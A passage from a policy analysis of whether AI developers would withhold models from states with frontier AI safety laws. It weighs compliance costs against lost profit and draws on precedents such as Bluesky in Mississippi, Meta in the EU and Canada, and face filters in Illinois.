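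Larkfield could gain something by blocking New Yorkers. Its model would fall outside New York's act, so it would avoid registration, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a share of the oversight charge. But Larkfield already has to write most of the same documents for California, so it would save only what New York adds. Illinois adds more because it requires an audit, so withdrawing from that state could save more.

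Blocking customers in New York makes no difference if some of Larkfield's engineers help build the model from an office in Manhattan, because Larkfield is then developing it partly in New York. Business customers raise a harder problem, because a software company in Texas might build Larkfield's model into an accounting program and sell the program to New Yorkers. The model could then be operating at least partly in New York, so a cautious Larkfield would also have to forbid its business customers from serving people there.

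Withholding is much more effective for a foreign developer. Vestmark, an imagined Danish company, trains and runs its models in Europe and has no American staff. If it closes its service to New Yorkers, it does not develop, deploy or operate a model in New York. Read literally, California's definition would cover Vestmark even if it had no Californian customers, but a state's courts generally have no power over a foreign company that lacks a meaningful connection to the state. Vestmark can therefore escape all three laws by leaving completely, though it would still have to meet European rules at home.

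The premise that withholding avoids the burden is therefore true for Vestmark, partly true for Larkfield in New York and Illinois, and false for Larkfield in California. Most of the companies in question are more like Larkfield. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and according to Newsom's veto message, reproduced by Zvi in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

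### Whether rivals would fill the gap

If one developer withdraws and another offers a model nearly as good, residents lose little, and the developer that left may lose its customers permanently. Critics therefore need a reason to think the whole industry would withdraw together, or that no competitor could replace the company that left.

The best argument that developers would withhold their models is that the same law applies to all the leading developers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a duty that is intolerable for one may be intolerable for the others. This is most plausible for open-weight models under the June 2025 bill. Liability for strangers' misuse would have threatened every large developer that published its weights, including any new entrant.

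But even the AI Alliance's prediction implies that New York would keep access to frontier AI, because closed models would stay on sale. It predicted that New York companies would either pay for something they could otherwise get free or use "subpar, outdated models". That would still hurt startups with little money, and it would matter to researchers who need to inspect a model's weights.

For closed models, developers' attitudes make a joint withdrawal unlikely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom that the amended SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, said that California should probably pass it. If two leading developers could accept a bill stricter than any of the enacted laws, a competitor that left a state would lose customers to them. Each company would do best if the others left and it stayed, so a collective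 withdrawal would be hard to sustain. An explicit agreement to withdraw might also break antitrust law.

Smaller developers, which the laws burden less or not at all, could also fill some of the gap. Their models may be worse than the withheld one, but how much worse will vary from month to month and task to task. Someone drafting emails may not notice a difference that matters to a research chemist.

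### Whether residents would lose more than they gain

The last premise compares a fairly certain loss with an uncertain benefit. Suppose that five million New Yorkers would each value the newest model at $10 a month more than the best alternative still available. Losing it for six months would cost them $300 million. To justify that loss, a law would have to reduce the chance of, say, a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points.

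People disagree about whether any law reduces risk enough to justify losing access to models, because they judge risks that haven't yet materialised differently. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, conceded that the amended bill would be among the least burdensome ways of reducing the risks if its supporters were right about where AI was heading. But he didn't think policy should rest on anyone's guesses about such an uncertain future. Lofgren likewise saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Anthropic saw more evidence of danger, and its letter to Newsom described a trend toward serious misuse, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". Someone who shares Anthropic's view could accept a fairly long loss of access, while someone who shares Ball's would object to almost any.

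Another reply is that a safety law may be meant to make developers withhold some models. New York's June 2025 bill, summarized in Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), included a ban on unreasonably risky models. If a company had withheld a model because of that ban, the law would have worked as intended, and it would be odd to count the missing model simply as a drawback. The bill's sponsors still seem to regard slower releases as desirable in some circumstances. In September 2026, Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech asked frontier laboratories to negotiate an independently verified agreement on pacing, according to a California State Senate press release.

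This reply is weaker than it looks because the enacted laws don't ban risky models, and nothing ensures that the models a company withholds are the dangerous ones. In response to these laws, a developer might withhold a model to keep a safety promise in its own framework, but it might equally do so to avoid an audit or a registration form.

The second problem is that withholding a dangerous model from New York alone does very little to protect New Yorkers, because a pathogen designed in New Jersey could spread to New York and a cyberattack can come from anywhere. To protect them, the developer would have to fix the model or withhold it everywhere. If the developer sells it in the other 49 states, New Yorkers face nearly the same catastrophic risk without the model's benefits or their own state's oversight of it. Critics rarely put it this way, but this is the strongest support for their claim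 that residents would lose on balance. The argument's strength depends on how much New York's law requires beyond California's, which a California developer would still have to follow.

### Withholding as a bargaining threat

A threat to withhold a model can change a law even if no company would carry it out, because legislators can't see a developer's accounts or plans and have to decide without knowing what it would do. Suppose they think a provision has a 5 percent chance of driving a major model out of the state, and that losing the model would cost residents $2 billion. The expected loss is $100 million. If they value the provision at $60 million, they should drop it, even if the developer knows that the true chance is zero.

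A legislator who knew a company's costs would ignore its threat to leave whenever leaving would hurt the company more than complying. The threat works because legislators are uncertain about those costs, and companies have little reason to reduce that uncertainty. Companies can also keep raising the possibility of leaving at almost no risk to themselves, as long as they don't commit to it. A chief executive who announces a departure and then stays will have trouble being believed next time, but a trade group that predicts departures in general doesn't commit any company to leaving. Kwon didn't commit anyone either when he endorsed a prediction by a member of Congress.

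In an August 2024 interview on the podcast Econ 102, Amodei treated companies' claims that they might leave California as negotiating tactics, according to the summary in Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*. He was talking about relocation rather than withholding models, and he had his own reasons to play down the threat, since he ran a rival company that had come to view the bill more favorably. Legislators who remember earlier warnings will give new ones less weight. Wiener told Lofgren that he had heard similar predictions about California's privacy law and that they had "consistently proven false".

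It is unclear whether the warnings that developers would withhold their models influenced California's decisions. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition to SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature later cut the maximum penalty in its successor. But the opponents made many arguments, and Newsom's veto message criticised the bill for concentrating on the largest models, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* notes.

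Some of the warnings were probably sincere, and a sincere warning is useful to legislators if it identifies which duty a company can't accept. CCIA's letter identified the provisions on third-party liability and contracts, which legislators could then narrow or remove. OpenAI's letter identified no such duty. Wiener complained that it failed to criticise a single provision of SB 1047, and Kwon's main request was for Congress to regulate frontier models instead, which state legislators could not have satisfied by amending the bill.

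## Why market incentives make withholding unlikely

In an R Street Institute letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition of trade groups warned that companies "may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here" under the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, argued that it would make little sense for companies to leave an economy the size of New York's, The Decoder reported.

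Even a large market would not keep developers in New York if complying with the law cost too much, so Bores also argued that compliance would cost little. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview about an early text of the bill, he said the bill would apply to any company that wanted "access to New York markets", but that these companies had largely promised the same things during the Biden administration. "All the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law," he told CNBC, as quoted in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), he summed up the duty as "You have to design your own safety plan and stick to it."

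That summary understated the bill Bores was defending, which also banned the release of unreasonably risky models. It fits the amended act much better. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a later report from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point," even though the think tank had published Rinehart's criticism of the bill.

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores also pointed out that New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial institutions in 2017, and that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware". This is mostly evidence about where banks locate. His other example, the SHIELD Act of 2019, is closer to the AI dispute because it requires data security from any business that handles New Yorkers' information, wherever the business is. A company could escape it by refusing New Yorkers as customers. Bores gave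 no figures on how many did, but a large exodus would have been hard to miss.

In *Frontier Model Safety*, a conference talk given shortly before the legislature voted in June 2025, Bores said that no individual company had opposed the bill publicly, though many big ones were pushing back in private. Their private lobbying is weak evidence of whether they would have left, because a company that planned to stay would have to pay the costs and so had at least as much reason to lobby.

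### The decision rule

A developer that cares only about profit should withhold a model from a state only if

C + L > P + R + B + G

The left side is what the developer saves by withholding, and the right side is what it loses. The terms are:

- C, the compliance cost avoided: the staff time, fees and state charges that the developer no longer pays. Work it must still do for another government doesn't count.
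- L, the expected liability avoided: the probability of each penalty or court judgment multiplied by its size, plus expected legal fees. Again, only liability that disappears when the developer leaves counts.
- P, the profit lost: revenue from the state's customers minus the cost of serving them, which is mainly computing power. Training costs don't reduce P, because the developer has already spent that money whether or not New Yorkers use the model.
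- R, customers lost to rivals: the later profit from people who switch during the absence and never return.
- B, damage to national business contracts: profit lost outside the state because some customers need one system for all their offices.
- G, the cost of geoblocking: the software, customer support and contract changes needed to refuse service by location, plus sales lost when the system blocks someone in New Jersey by mistake.

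A developer that withholds a model from one state may also lose business elsewhere. A bank with 2,000 employees in Manhattan and 8,000 elsewhere will not want two AI systems, so a developer that can't serve the Manhattan office may lose all 10,000 users.

How much a developer would lose by withholding its models from a state depends on whether competitors stay, and the leading developers often disagree about which laws they can accept. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes one such disagreement, over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. A company that left Massachusetts over such a law could expect at least one major rival to stay and serve its customers.

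### A worked example

The main example in the table is a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, half of it from the United States. Its US sales are divided among the states in proportion to their economic output, and it keeps 50 cents of each dollar after paying to serve the customer. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes a patchwork of state rules, puts California's share of US output at 14 percent. The other states' shares are rounded assumptions. For comparison, the table also includes Larkfield, the imagined California developer with $2 billion in revenue, under the same assumptions about sales and margin.

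| State | Share of US output | Yearly profit there, $50 billion developer | Yearly profit there, Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 14% | $1.75 billion | $70 million |
| New York | 8% | $1 billion | $40 million |
| Illinois | 4% | $500 million | $20 million |
| Vermont | 0.15% | $19 million | $750,000 |

If the large developer withdraws all its models from New York for a year, P is $1 billion. That is half of the $2 billion in New York revenue, which is 8 percent of $25 billion.

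Estimating the other losses requires further assumptions. If a tenth of the New York customers never come back, and each would have stayed for three more years, R is $300 million. If companies with staff both in New York and elsewhere spend $5 billion a year with the developer outside New York, and 4 percent of that spending moves to a rival, B is $100 million at the same margin. Adding $10 million for geoblocking brings the right side of the rule to $1.41 billion.

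Suppose a developer's compliance costs are $10 million a year, about 35 times the highest of Rinehart's chatbot estimates, and it also owes $10 million in penalties, the maximum for a first violation and three later ones. The developer would save $20 million by leaving and lose about 70 times as much.

The break-even cost for New York is therefore $1.41 billion a year. If compliance costs $10 million, the state would have to impose more than 460 maximum penalties of $3 million in one year before a developer would save money by leaving.

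The assumed 8 percent may be too low, since New York's banks, law firms and media companies probably buy more AI than the average business. The assumed margin may be too high. But even an unprofitable developer can lose money by leaving New York, as long as its customers there pay more than it costs to serve them. Free users are an exception, because developers serve them at a loss now in the hope of earning subscription or advertising revenue later.

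A shortage of computing power would change the result more. A developer with more demand than its chips could serve could give New York's share of its computing power to customers in Ohio or India, and would lose only the difference between what they pay and what New York customers pay. If the new customers paid 90 percent as much, P would fall from $1 billion to $200 million, and the total loss would fall to $610 million, which is still 30 times the savings.

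The developer would also lose less if it withheld only its newest model. If 70 percent of its New York business continued on older models, P would be $300 million. But it would save less too, since most of its duties in New York would remain.

Vermont is a much closer case. If R and B shrink in proportion to the state's economy and geoblocking still costs $10 million, the large developer's break-even cost is about $36 million, compared with the $20 million in assumed costs. Geoblocking makes up more than a quarter of that $36 million, and a developer that has already built the system to block one state can block another cheaply.

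Larkfield's break-even cost in Vermont is only about $1 million plus the cost of geoblocking. Complying with a Vermont law that required a separate audit could easily cost more than that. Most compliance costs don't depend on a developer's size, but larger developers have more profit at stake, so the companies most likely to leave a small state are those not far above the $500 million revenue threshold. Bores's argument about the size of New York's economy is strong for New York but doesn't apply to a state as small as Vermont.

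### Which costs a developer can escape by leaving

The example favors the withholding argument by assuming that leaving New York would save the full $20 million. Most of the work the frontier laws require concerns the company or the model, so the developer needs to do it only once, no matter how many states require it.

Suppose Larkfield spends $2 million a year on its framework, risk assessments and release reports for California, and another $300,000 on New York's registration, charge and shorter incident deadline. Leaving New York would save only the $300,000. The framework describes how Larkfield tests and protects its models, so Larkfield can't drop it in New York while keeping it in California.

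The additions are small partly because New York's act closely matches California's, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he had also copied an earlier California law, which limited employers' claims to their workers' inventions. He said the technology industry ended up supporting his version because an identical law meant no additional work.

A developer could try to avoid the shared work by leaving all three states. California, New York and Illinois account for 26 percent of the US economy, so under the assumptions above, the $50 billion developer would give up $3.25 billion a year in profit. California would still require a framework if the developer trained its models there.

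Costs that rise with each user are different, because a company can avoid them by leaving the state. If New York required chatbot companies to check every user's identity, at $3 a person each year, a company with five million users there would save the whole $15 million a year by leaving, since checks on New Yorkers are of no use in California. Whether it should leave depends on what each user is worth. If a free user brings in $2 a year, the company loses $1 a year on each one it keeps.

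When a law adds a cost for each user, the size of the state doesn't affect whether leaving makes sense. A company that loses $1 per user has a reason to leave California as well as Vermont, unless it can charge for the service or some of the users will become paying customers. The usual argument that a market is too big to leave is therefore weak for laws with high per-user costs, even in the largest states, but much stronger for the frontier laws, because nearly all their costs are fixed.

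### How one state's rule becomes a national standard

A company that stays in a regulated state must decide whether to follow the state's rule only there or everywhere. If enough companies follow it everywhere to avoid the cost of separate practices, the rule becomes a de facto national standard, even though no other legislature has voted on it.

People call this the California effect when the rule comes from California. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives vehicle emission standards and consumer privacy as precedents, and predicts that SB 53 will have a similar influence. The European version is called the Brussels effect, after *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford 2012), a law review article on how EU rules spread abroad without help from international institutions or other governments.

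Bradford's theory has five conditions. The regulating government needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical or expensive to treat the regulated market separately.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to EU regulation of AI. They argued that companies are more likely to sell one compliant product everywhere when the regulated market is large, both in absolute terms and relative to the rest of the world, and they found that the AI industry's market generally favours the effect. An American state has a smaller market than the EU, but the frontier laws require companies to change much less.

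Frontier AI meets the condition about market size in California and probably in New York. It meets the condition about separate treatment unevenly, because only some parts of an AI service are easy to vary by location. A developer can show a warning label only to users in Illinois, but retraining a model for Illinois would be very expensive. A framework published on a website is already public everywhere, so extending it to Ohio costs nothing.

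Consumers can't easily leave a state to get a chatbot, which satisfies another condition. But some of California's influence comes from the companies based there. Will Rinehart told the magazine Reason that any comprehensive California AI law would probably become the "de facto national standard", citing both the size of the market and the concentration of AI companies in the state. Companies can move more easily than consumers, so the influence that comes from hosting them is less secure.

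The states are still developing their ability to enforce these laws. New York's oversight office has only just begun hiring, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. The laws also aren't especially strict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the modest approaches that became law mirror what the industry already does. State laws like these can easily set a national standard, but it is hard to tell when they have, because a company that publishes its framework to the whole country might have done so without any law.

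Critics of state regulation also complain about this kind of influence. Speaking to Reason about state policy experiments, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that many state AI bills "impose costs well beyond their borders". If that is true of the frontier laws, a developer can't avoid most of their cost by blocking one state's residents. It is hard to believe that the same duty would both spread nationwide and drive models out of a state, though a critic can hold those views about different laws.

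### Where the counterargument weakens

The enacted penalties are small and capped, which keeps L low, but other laws might not do this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the vetoed SB 1047 would have set penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those penalties would be up to $100 million and $300 million. The large developer in the example would still stay in New York unless it expected about five $300 million penalties a year, but a one-in-eight chance of a single one would be enough to make it leave Vermont.

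Open-ended liability gives developers a stronger reason to leave. In his conference talk, Bores described a Rhode Island proposal to make developers strictly liable for harm from their models, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. If Rhode Island has 0.3 percent of US output, the $50 billion developer's break-even cost there is about $63 million, so a 7 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment would justify leaving. For Larkfield, a chance of around 0.3 percent might be enough. Leaving wouldn't remove all the risk, since a model misused in Massachusetts can still hurt people in Rhode Island. But a cautious board or insurer might not wait to find out how the courts would treat that case.

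A ban on release is different because a developer can obey it by withholding the model. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that the ban in New York's June 2025 bill depended on the developer's own tests. A developer with borderline results might therefore have kept its model out of New York while it ran more tests or negotiated with the attorney general. A month's delay would cost the large developer at most $83 million in New York profit, and much less if customers kept using an older model. Under a vague ban, a short delay is far more plausible than a permanent withdrawal.

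A minor product may earn too little in a state to cover the cost of complying with its laws. An experimental research tool with $10 million in annual US revenue would make about $400,000 in profit from New York, and a few weeks of legal work could use that up. The frontier laws seldom create this problem because their duties apply to the model, and a small product built on an existing model normally requires no new report.

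The rule gives the least reassurance about free open-weight models, because P is close to zero and changing the licence costs almost nothing. Free releases do bring the developer benefits, such as outside improvements to its models and a larger pool of engineers who know how to use them. But these benefits are hard to price, and a cautious lawyer may ignore them. A future law could also restore the liability that New York's amendment removed.

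A company might also leave a state for political reasons, even at a loss. Suppose withdrawing from Vermont costs the large developer $36 million but persuades ten other states to drop bills that would have cost it $5 million each. The developer would save $14 million overall. Small states like Vermont have another reason to worry about withdrawal, because a company loses the least money by leaving a small state to deter others.

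In a large state, political spending is a much cheaper way to fight a law than withholding a model. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent $7.6 million against Bores's campaign for Congress. The large developer in the example earns that much profit in New York in less than three days. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him, so a company that boycotted New York on principle could not count on the rest of the industry to join it. Companies also change their political positions. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026.

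## When companies have withheld products from a place

Companies have kept products out of states and countries because of local laws. They have removed face filters in Illinois, pulled a social network from Mississippi, released AI features late in Europe, and dropped news from Facebook in Canada. In most of these cases the company removed a minor feature or left a small market. A few cases weaken the claim that developers would never leave a large state.

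A list of withdrawals can't show how often laws cause them, since companies that comply and stay rarely make the news. Comparing a company that left with rivals that stayed under the same law is more useful, as is looking at a company that left one place and complied in another.

### Bluesky in Mississippi

Bluesky, a social network with a small staff, blocked Mississippi in 2025 while obeying online safety laws elsewhere. Mississippi's law requires platforms to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify the age of everyone who opens an account, and to get a parent's approval for minors. Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) put the fines at up to $10,000 per user. At that rate, a platform with 20,000 users in the state could be fined $200 million, even if it earned little from those users.

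The law's future was also in doubt. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued in June 2024, and a federal judge stopped the law before it took effect. An appeals court then let the state enforce it while the case continued, and on August 14, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, according to Route Fifty's *Bluesky blocks access in Mississippi, citing free speech and privacy concerns* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order even though he thought the law was probably unconstitutional. Bluesky therefore faced the cost of building an age-check system for a law that the courts might strike down. It blocked access from Mississippi on August 22 and said the block would last until the courts ruled.

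Bluesky's block in Mississippi lasted about fifteen weeks. On December 8 the company readmitted adults who proved their age through an outside service, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults*. It kept minors out because it still refused to build the parental consent and tracking systems. The law hadn't changed, and the lawsuit was ongoing.

The cost of complying had probably fallen. In September Bluesky had decided to introduce age checks in South Dakota and Wyoming, according to the digital rights group EFF (2025). Bluesky also applied its December policy in Australia, according to Mississippi Today's *Bluesky social media app restores access for adult Mississippians* (2025). Bluesky said it now had "the technical means to offer a choice for older users". If so, similar rules in several places made it cheaper to return to Mississippi, because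 the company could use one system for all of them.

Bluesky, a small company, rejected Mississippi's age checks but accepted them in several other places. It followed the UK's Online Safety Act and a Texas law on children's safety. It said the UK required age checks only for certain content and features, whereas Mississippi required them for every user and made the company track which users were children. Mississippi's law also set fines per user.

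Bluesky's larger rivals Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X stayed in Mississippi, and by December none had introduced the required checks, the Mississippi Free Press found. Neither side of the AI dispute says much about this option of staying without complying. Meta said it was still assessing its options while the case went through the courts. The state attorney general's office did not answer the newspaper's questions about enforcement. EFF argues that age-check laws entrench big companies because small ones can't afford to comply, but in Mississippi the big companies hadn't complied either, and their advantage was that they could bear the legal risk of waiting.

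Frontier developers would find it harder than social networks to delay compliance without being noticed. A missing framework or registration is obvious on the first day, whereas an outsider may need months to learn how a social network checks users' ages.

Some smaller services left Mississippi, at least in part. The online journal Dreamwidth announced a temporary block there from September 1, and the neighborhood network Nextdoor stopped under-18s in the state from opening accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*. Lawyers quoted in the article said it was unclear which age-check technologies would protect a company from enforcement.

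Bluesky's block was also easy to get around. The Free Press interviewed six Mississippi users, and four had used a virtual private network, which makes a device appear to be somewhere else. Another found that the app worked on her phone's mobile data but not on Wi-Fi. People could presumably get around a geoblock on an AI model in the same ways, so determined residents would still have some access to a withheld model, as would any residents whom the law was meant to restrain.

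### Pornhub in Texas

State Representative Fabian Nelson, who co-wrote the social media law, told the Free Press that a 2023 law requiring age checks on pornography sites had already driven some companies out of Mississippi. He did not regard this as a failure, since the law's purpose was to protect minors.

Aylo, the company that owns Pornhub, also blocked users in Texas in March 2024, after an appeals court allowed the state to enforce its own age-check law. Texas was a much larger market, with the second-largest economy of any state. Aylo said that the checks endangered users' privacy and drove users to sites that ignored the law, and it wanted age checks on devices instead. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025, but Aylo kept its block in place.

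Aylo had tried complying in Louisiana, and said that its traffic there fell by about 80 percent. Aylo has an interest in the dispute, but the figure helps explain how a company can afford to leave a large state. Under the decision rule, a company that withholds its product loses the profit it would have made after complying. If four-fifths of customers refuse to show identification, only a fifth of the original revenue is at stake. The frontier laws don't drive users away like this, because a person who opens a chatbot never encounters the developer's framework or incident reports.

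### Face filters and therapy apps in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give notice and get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. If a million people used a feature that collected these scans without proper consent, the company could owe $1 billion. Texas has a similar law with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, though only its attorney general can enforce it.

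In January 2018, a feature in Google's Arts & Culture app that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings became popular, but people in Illinois and Texas couldn't use it. In May 2022, Meta switched off some camera filters and avatars on Facebook and Instagram in both states. Meta said that the technology wasn't facial recognition and that it wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits. It had recently paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case about photo tagging, and Texas had sued it that February.

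Meta soon brought the filters back in Texas for users who opted in, roughly as the law required. Snapchat faced the same law in Illinois but had more to lose by removing face filters, because its business depends on them much more than Facebook's does. It kept them running there and agreed in 2022 to pay $35 million to settle a claim under the act. Illinois softened the act in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery, after the state's highest court had ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation.

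Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy bars AI from independently providing mental-health treatment or making therapeutic decisions, but allows some administrative and supplementary uses (Scribner 2026, *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*). Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. Ash, a chatbot sold for emotional support, stopped serving Illinois. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that its app showed people there a message urging them to write to their legislators and complaining that the law banned Ash but not general-purpose chatbots. The makers of some other wellness apps changed nothing while they waited for the law to become clearer.

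An app that offers therapy has to change what it does or leave a state that bans AI therapy, however much it spends on compliance. Ash's departure is therefore closer to an intended effect of the law than to an accidental loss. None of the three frontier laws bans a kind of product.

### AI features in the European Union

The European cases are the closest precedents for frontier AI and the best evidence that companies will withhold products from a rich market of about 450 million people. Meta's is the one Zoe Lofgren cited in her 2024 letter against California's bill.

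In June 2024 Apple announced that European iPhone users would not get Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, that year. It blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open their systems to competitors' products. Apple said that opening its systems in this way could compromise users' privacy and security. Fines under the act can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, suggested Apple was admitting that the features would restrict competition.

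The features came to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later. The law may not have caused the whole delay, because the version that reached Europe was also the first to support French, German, Italian and Spanish. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) lists legal worries as only one of six kinds of reason why organizations abandon AI systems, along with technical trouble, lack of resources and changes in priorities. The paper is about abandonment, not regional delays, but in either case a company can find it easier to blame a regulator than to admit that its work is unfinished. Even so, the law seems to have mattered to Apple, because Europeans could use the features in English from October on Mac computers, whose operating system the EU had not designated under the act.

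In June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta responded by postponing its AI assistant in Europe. It released a limited version in March 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. When it released those models that September, the licence gave no rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products others had built with them. The next generation, released in April 2025, had the same restriction.

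Meta complained about how regulators would apply EU privacy law to training data, not about the EU's AI safety rules. It still planned to offer the models in the UK, where privacy law is nearly identical, because it expected less uncertainty there. Lofgren was right that Meta had withheld advanced models from a large market, but a dispute over personal data is weak evidence of whether a duty to publish a safety framework would have the same result.

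Rivals did not follow Meta. The French company Mistral released its own open multimodal model the same month, and ChatGPT remained available throughout the EU.

### News in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, requires the largest platforms to pay news organizations whose work appears on them. Meta started removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, before the act's payment rules took effect. Removing news entirely put the company outside the act. Meta argued that publishers chose to post their stories and benefited from the traffic, and that news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their feeds. The government's draft rules implied that Meta would owe roughly C$60 million a year.

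Meta seems to have lost little. Citing figures from two analytics companies, Reuters reported that Canadians' use of Facebook had hardly changed in the first weeks of the block. News publishers lost an important source of readers. The block was still in place more than two years later, making it one of the longest withdrawals by a large technology company.

Google had threatened to remove news links too, but losing news would hurt a search engine much more than a social network. In November 2023 Google agreed to pay a single capped sum of C$100 million a year, which the government accepted in place of open-ended negotiations with publishers. The threat helped Google limit its liability, and Google never had to carry it out.

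### Conditions that favour withholding

The table compares the cases with the frontier laws.

| Case | Kind of cost | Possible liability | Legal uncertainty | Market | Ease of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face filters, Illinois and Texas | Per user | $1,000 to $25,000 per violation | High: do filters count as face scans? | Two large states | Easy: one feature |
| Bluesky, Mississippi | Per company and per user | Up to $10,000 per user | High: pending lawsuit | Small state | Whole service |
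| Pornhub, Texas | Per user, plus customers who refuse checks | Up to $10,000 a day, more if minors get in | High until June 2025 | Large state | Whole service |
| Ash, Illinois | A ban | Up to $10,000 per violation | Some: what counts as therapy? | Large state | Whole app |
| Apple Intelligence, EU | Per company | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue | High | Very large | Easy: a set of features |
| Meta's AI, EU | Per company | Up to 4% of worldwide revenue | High | Very large | Easy: a new assistant and a licence clause |
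| News, Canada | A yearly payment | Roughly C$60 million a year | Some: payments not yet settled | Medium | Easy: a small part of the feed |
| Frontier laws | Per company | Usually up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Some: vague reporting terms, new audits | Three large states | Hard: the main product |

Nobody can measure how much each condition contributes, because there are so few cases and each has several causes. Some patterns are still clear enough to use.

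Companies sometimes withhold products even from large markets. Apple and Meta held features back from the whole EU, and Aylo left Texas. Market size matters more when a company is deciding whether to leave altogether, and neither Apple nor Meta stopped offering its main products in Europe. The argument that New York is too big to abandon is probably right about ChatGPT, but it may not hold for every new feature.

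Companies were more willing to withhold a product when doing so would not damage their main business. The best evidence comes from comparing companies under the same law. Snapchat kept its filters when Meta removed its own, and Google paid for news when Meta removed it. In both cases, the company that kept the product depended on it more.

In most of the cases, liability grows with the number of users or with a company's worldwide revenue. If the law is unclear, a company that misreads it can lose far more than it earns in that market. Uncertainty also gives companies a reason to wait, because a company that blocks a state during a lawsuit can return if the law falls, whereas one that builds a compliance system can't recover the money it spent. But waiting can be a poor choice, since courts may let the state enforce the law. In October 2026 a federal appeals court let Georgia enforce its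 age-check law for social media because NetChoice hadn't shown it was likely to win, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*.

In every case, withdrawing also ended the company's duty. Meta owed Canadian publishers nothing for news it no longer carried, and Bluesky did not have to check ages in a state where it had no users.

### How the frontier laws compare

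The frontier laws meet few of these conditions. Their costs are mostly fixed, their penalties are capped, and a developer that trains its models in California would still have duties there if it left the market. Frontier models are also the main product OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so removing them from New York would be closer to Google dropping news from its search engine than to Facebook dropping news from its feed.

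Delaying a single feature, as Apple did in Europe, would also do little for an AI developer. Apple could avoid a duty to share a feature by not launching it, but a developer that kept a new voice mode out of Illinois while selling the underlying model there would still owe the state the same reports and audit.

Legal uncertainty is the condition the frontier laws come closest to meeting, because their reporting terms are vague and the Illinois audit is untried. In the earlier cases, however, companies facing uncertainty also risked losing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In New York, a company risks at most $1 million for a first reporting mistake.

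Open-weight models are the exception here as well. Meta's European licence left the model on the internet but withdrew permission to use it from businesses in the EU. The AI Alliance predicted that developers would do the same in New York, though Meta was responding to privacy rules backed by fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. A state law that restored developers' liability for misuse by strangers could well lead them to add a similar clause for New York.

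The cases also suggest that a future state law would be most likely to drive AI companies out if a small state fined them for each user under a standard that courts had not yet tested. Those were most of the reasons Bluesky left Mississippi. The largest developers might stay, as Meta and X did there, and accept the risk of losing in court.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

A state can also be the one that tries to stop an AI service. Florida is not one of the three states with frontier laws, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, is asking a court to restrict OpenAI under existing consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance law.

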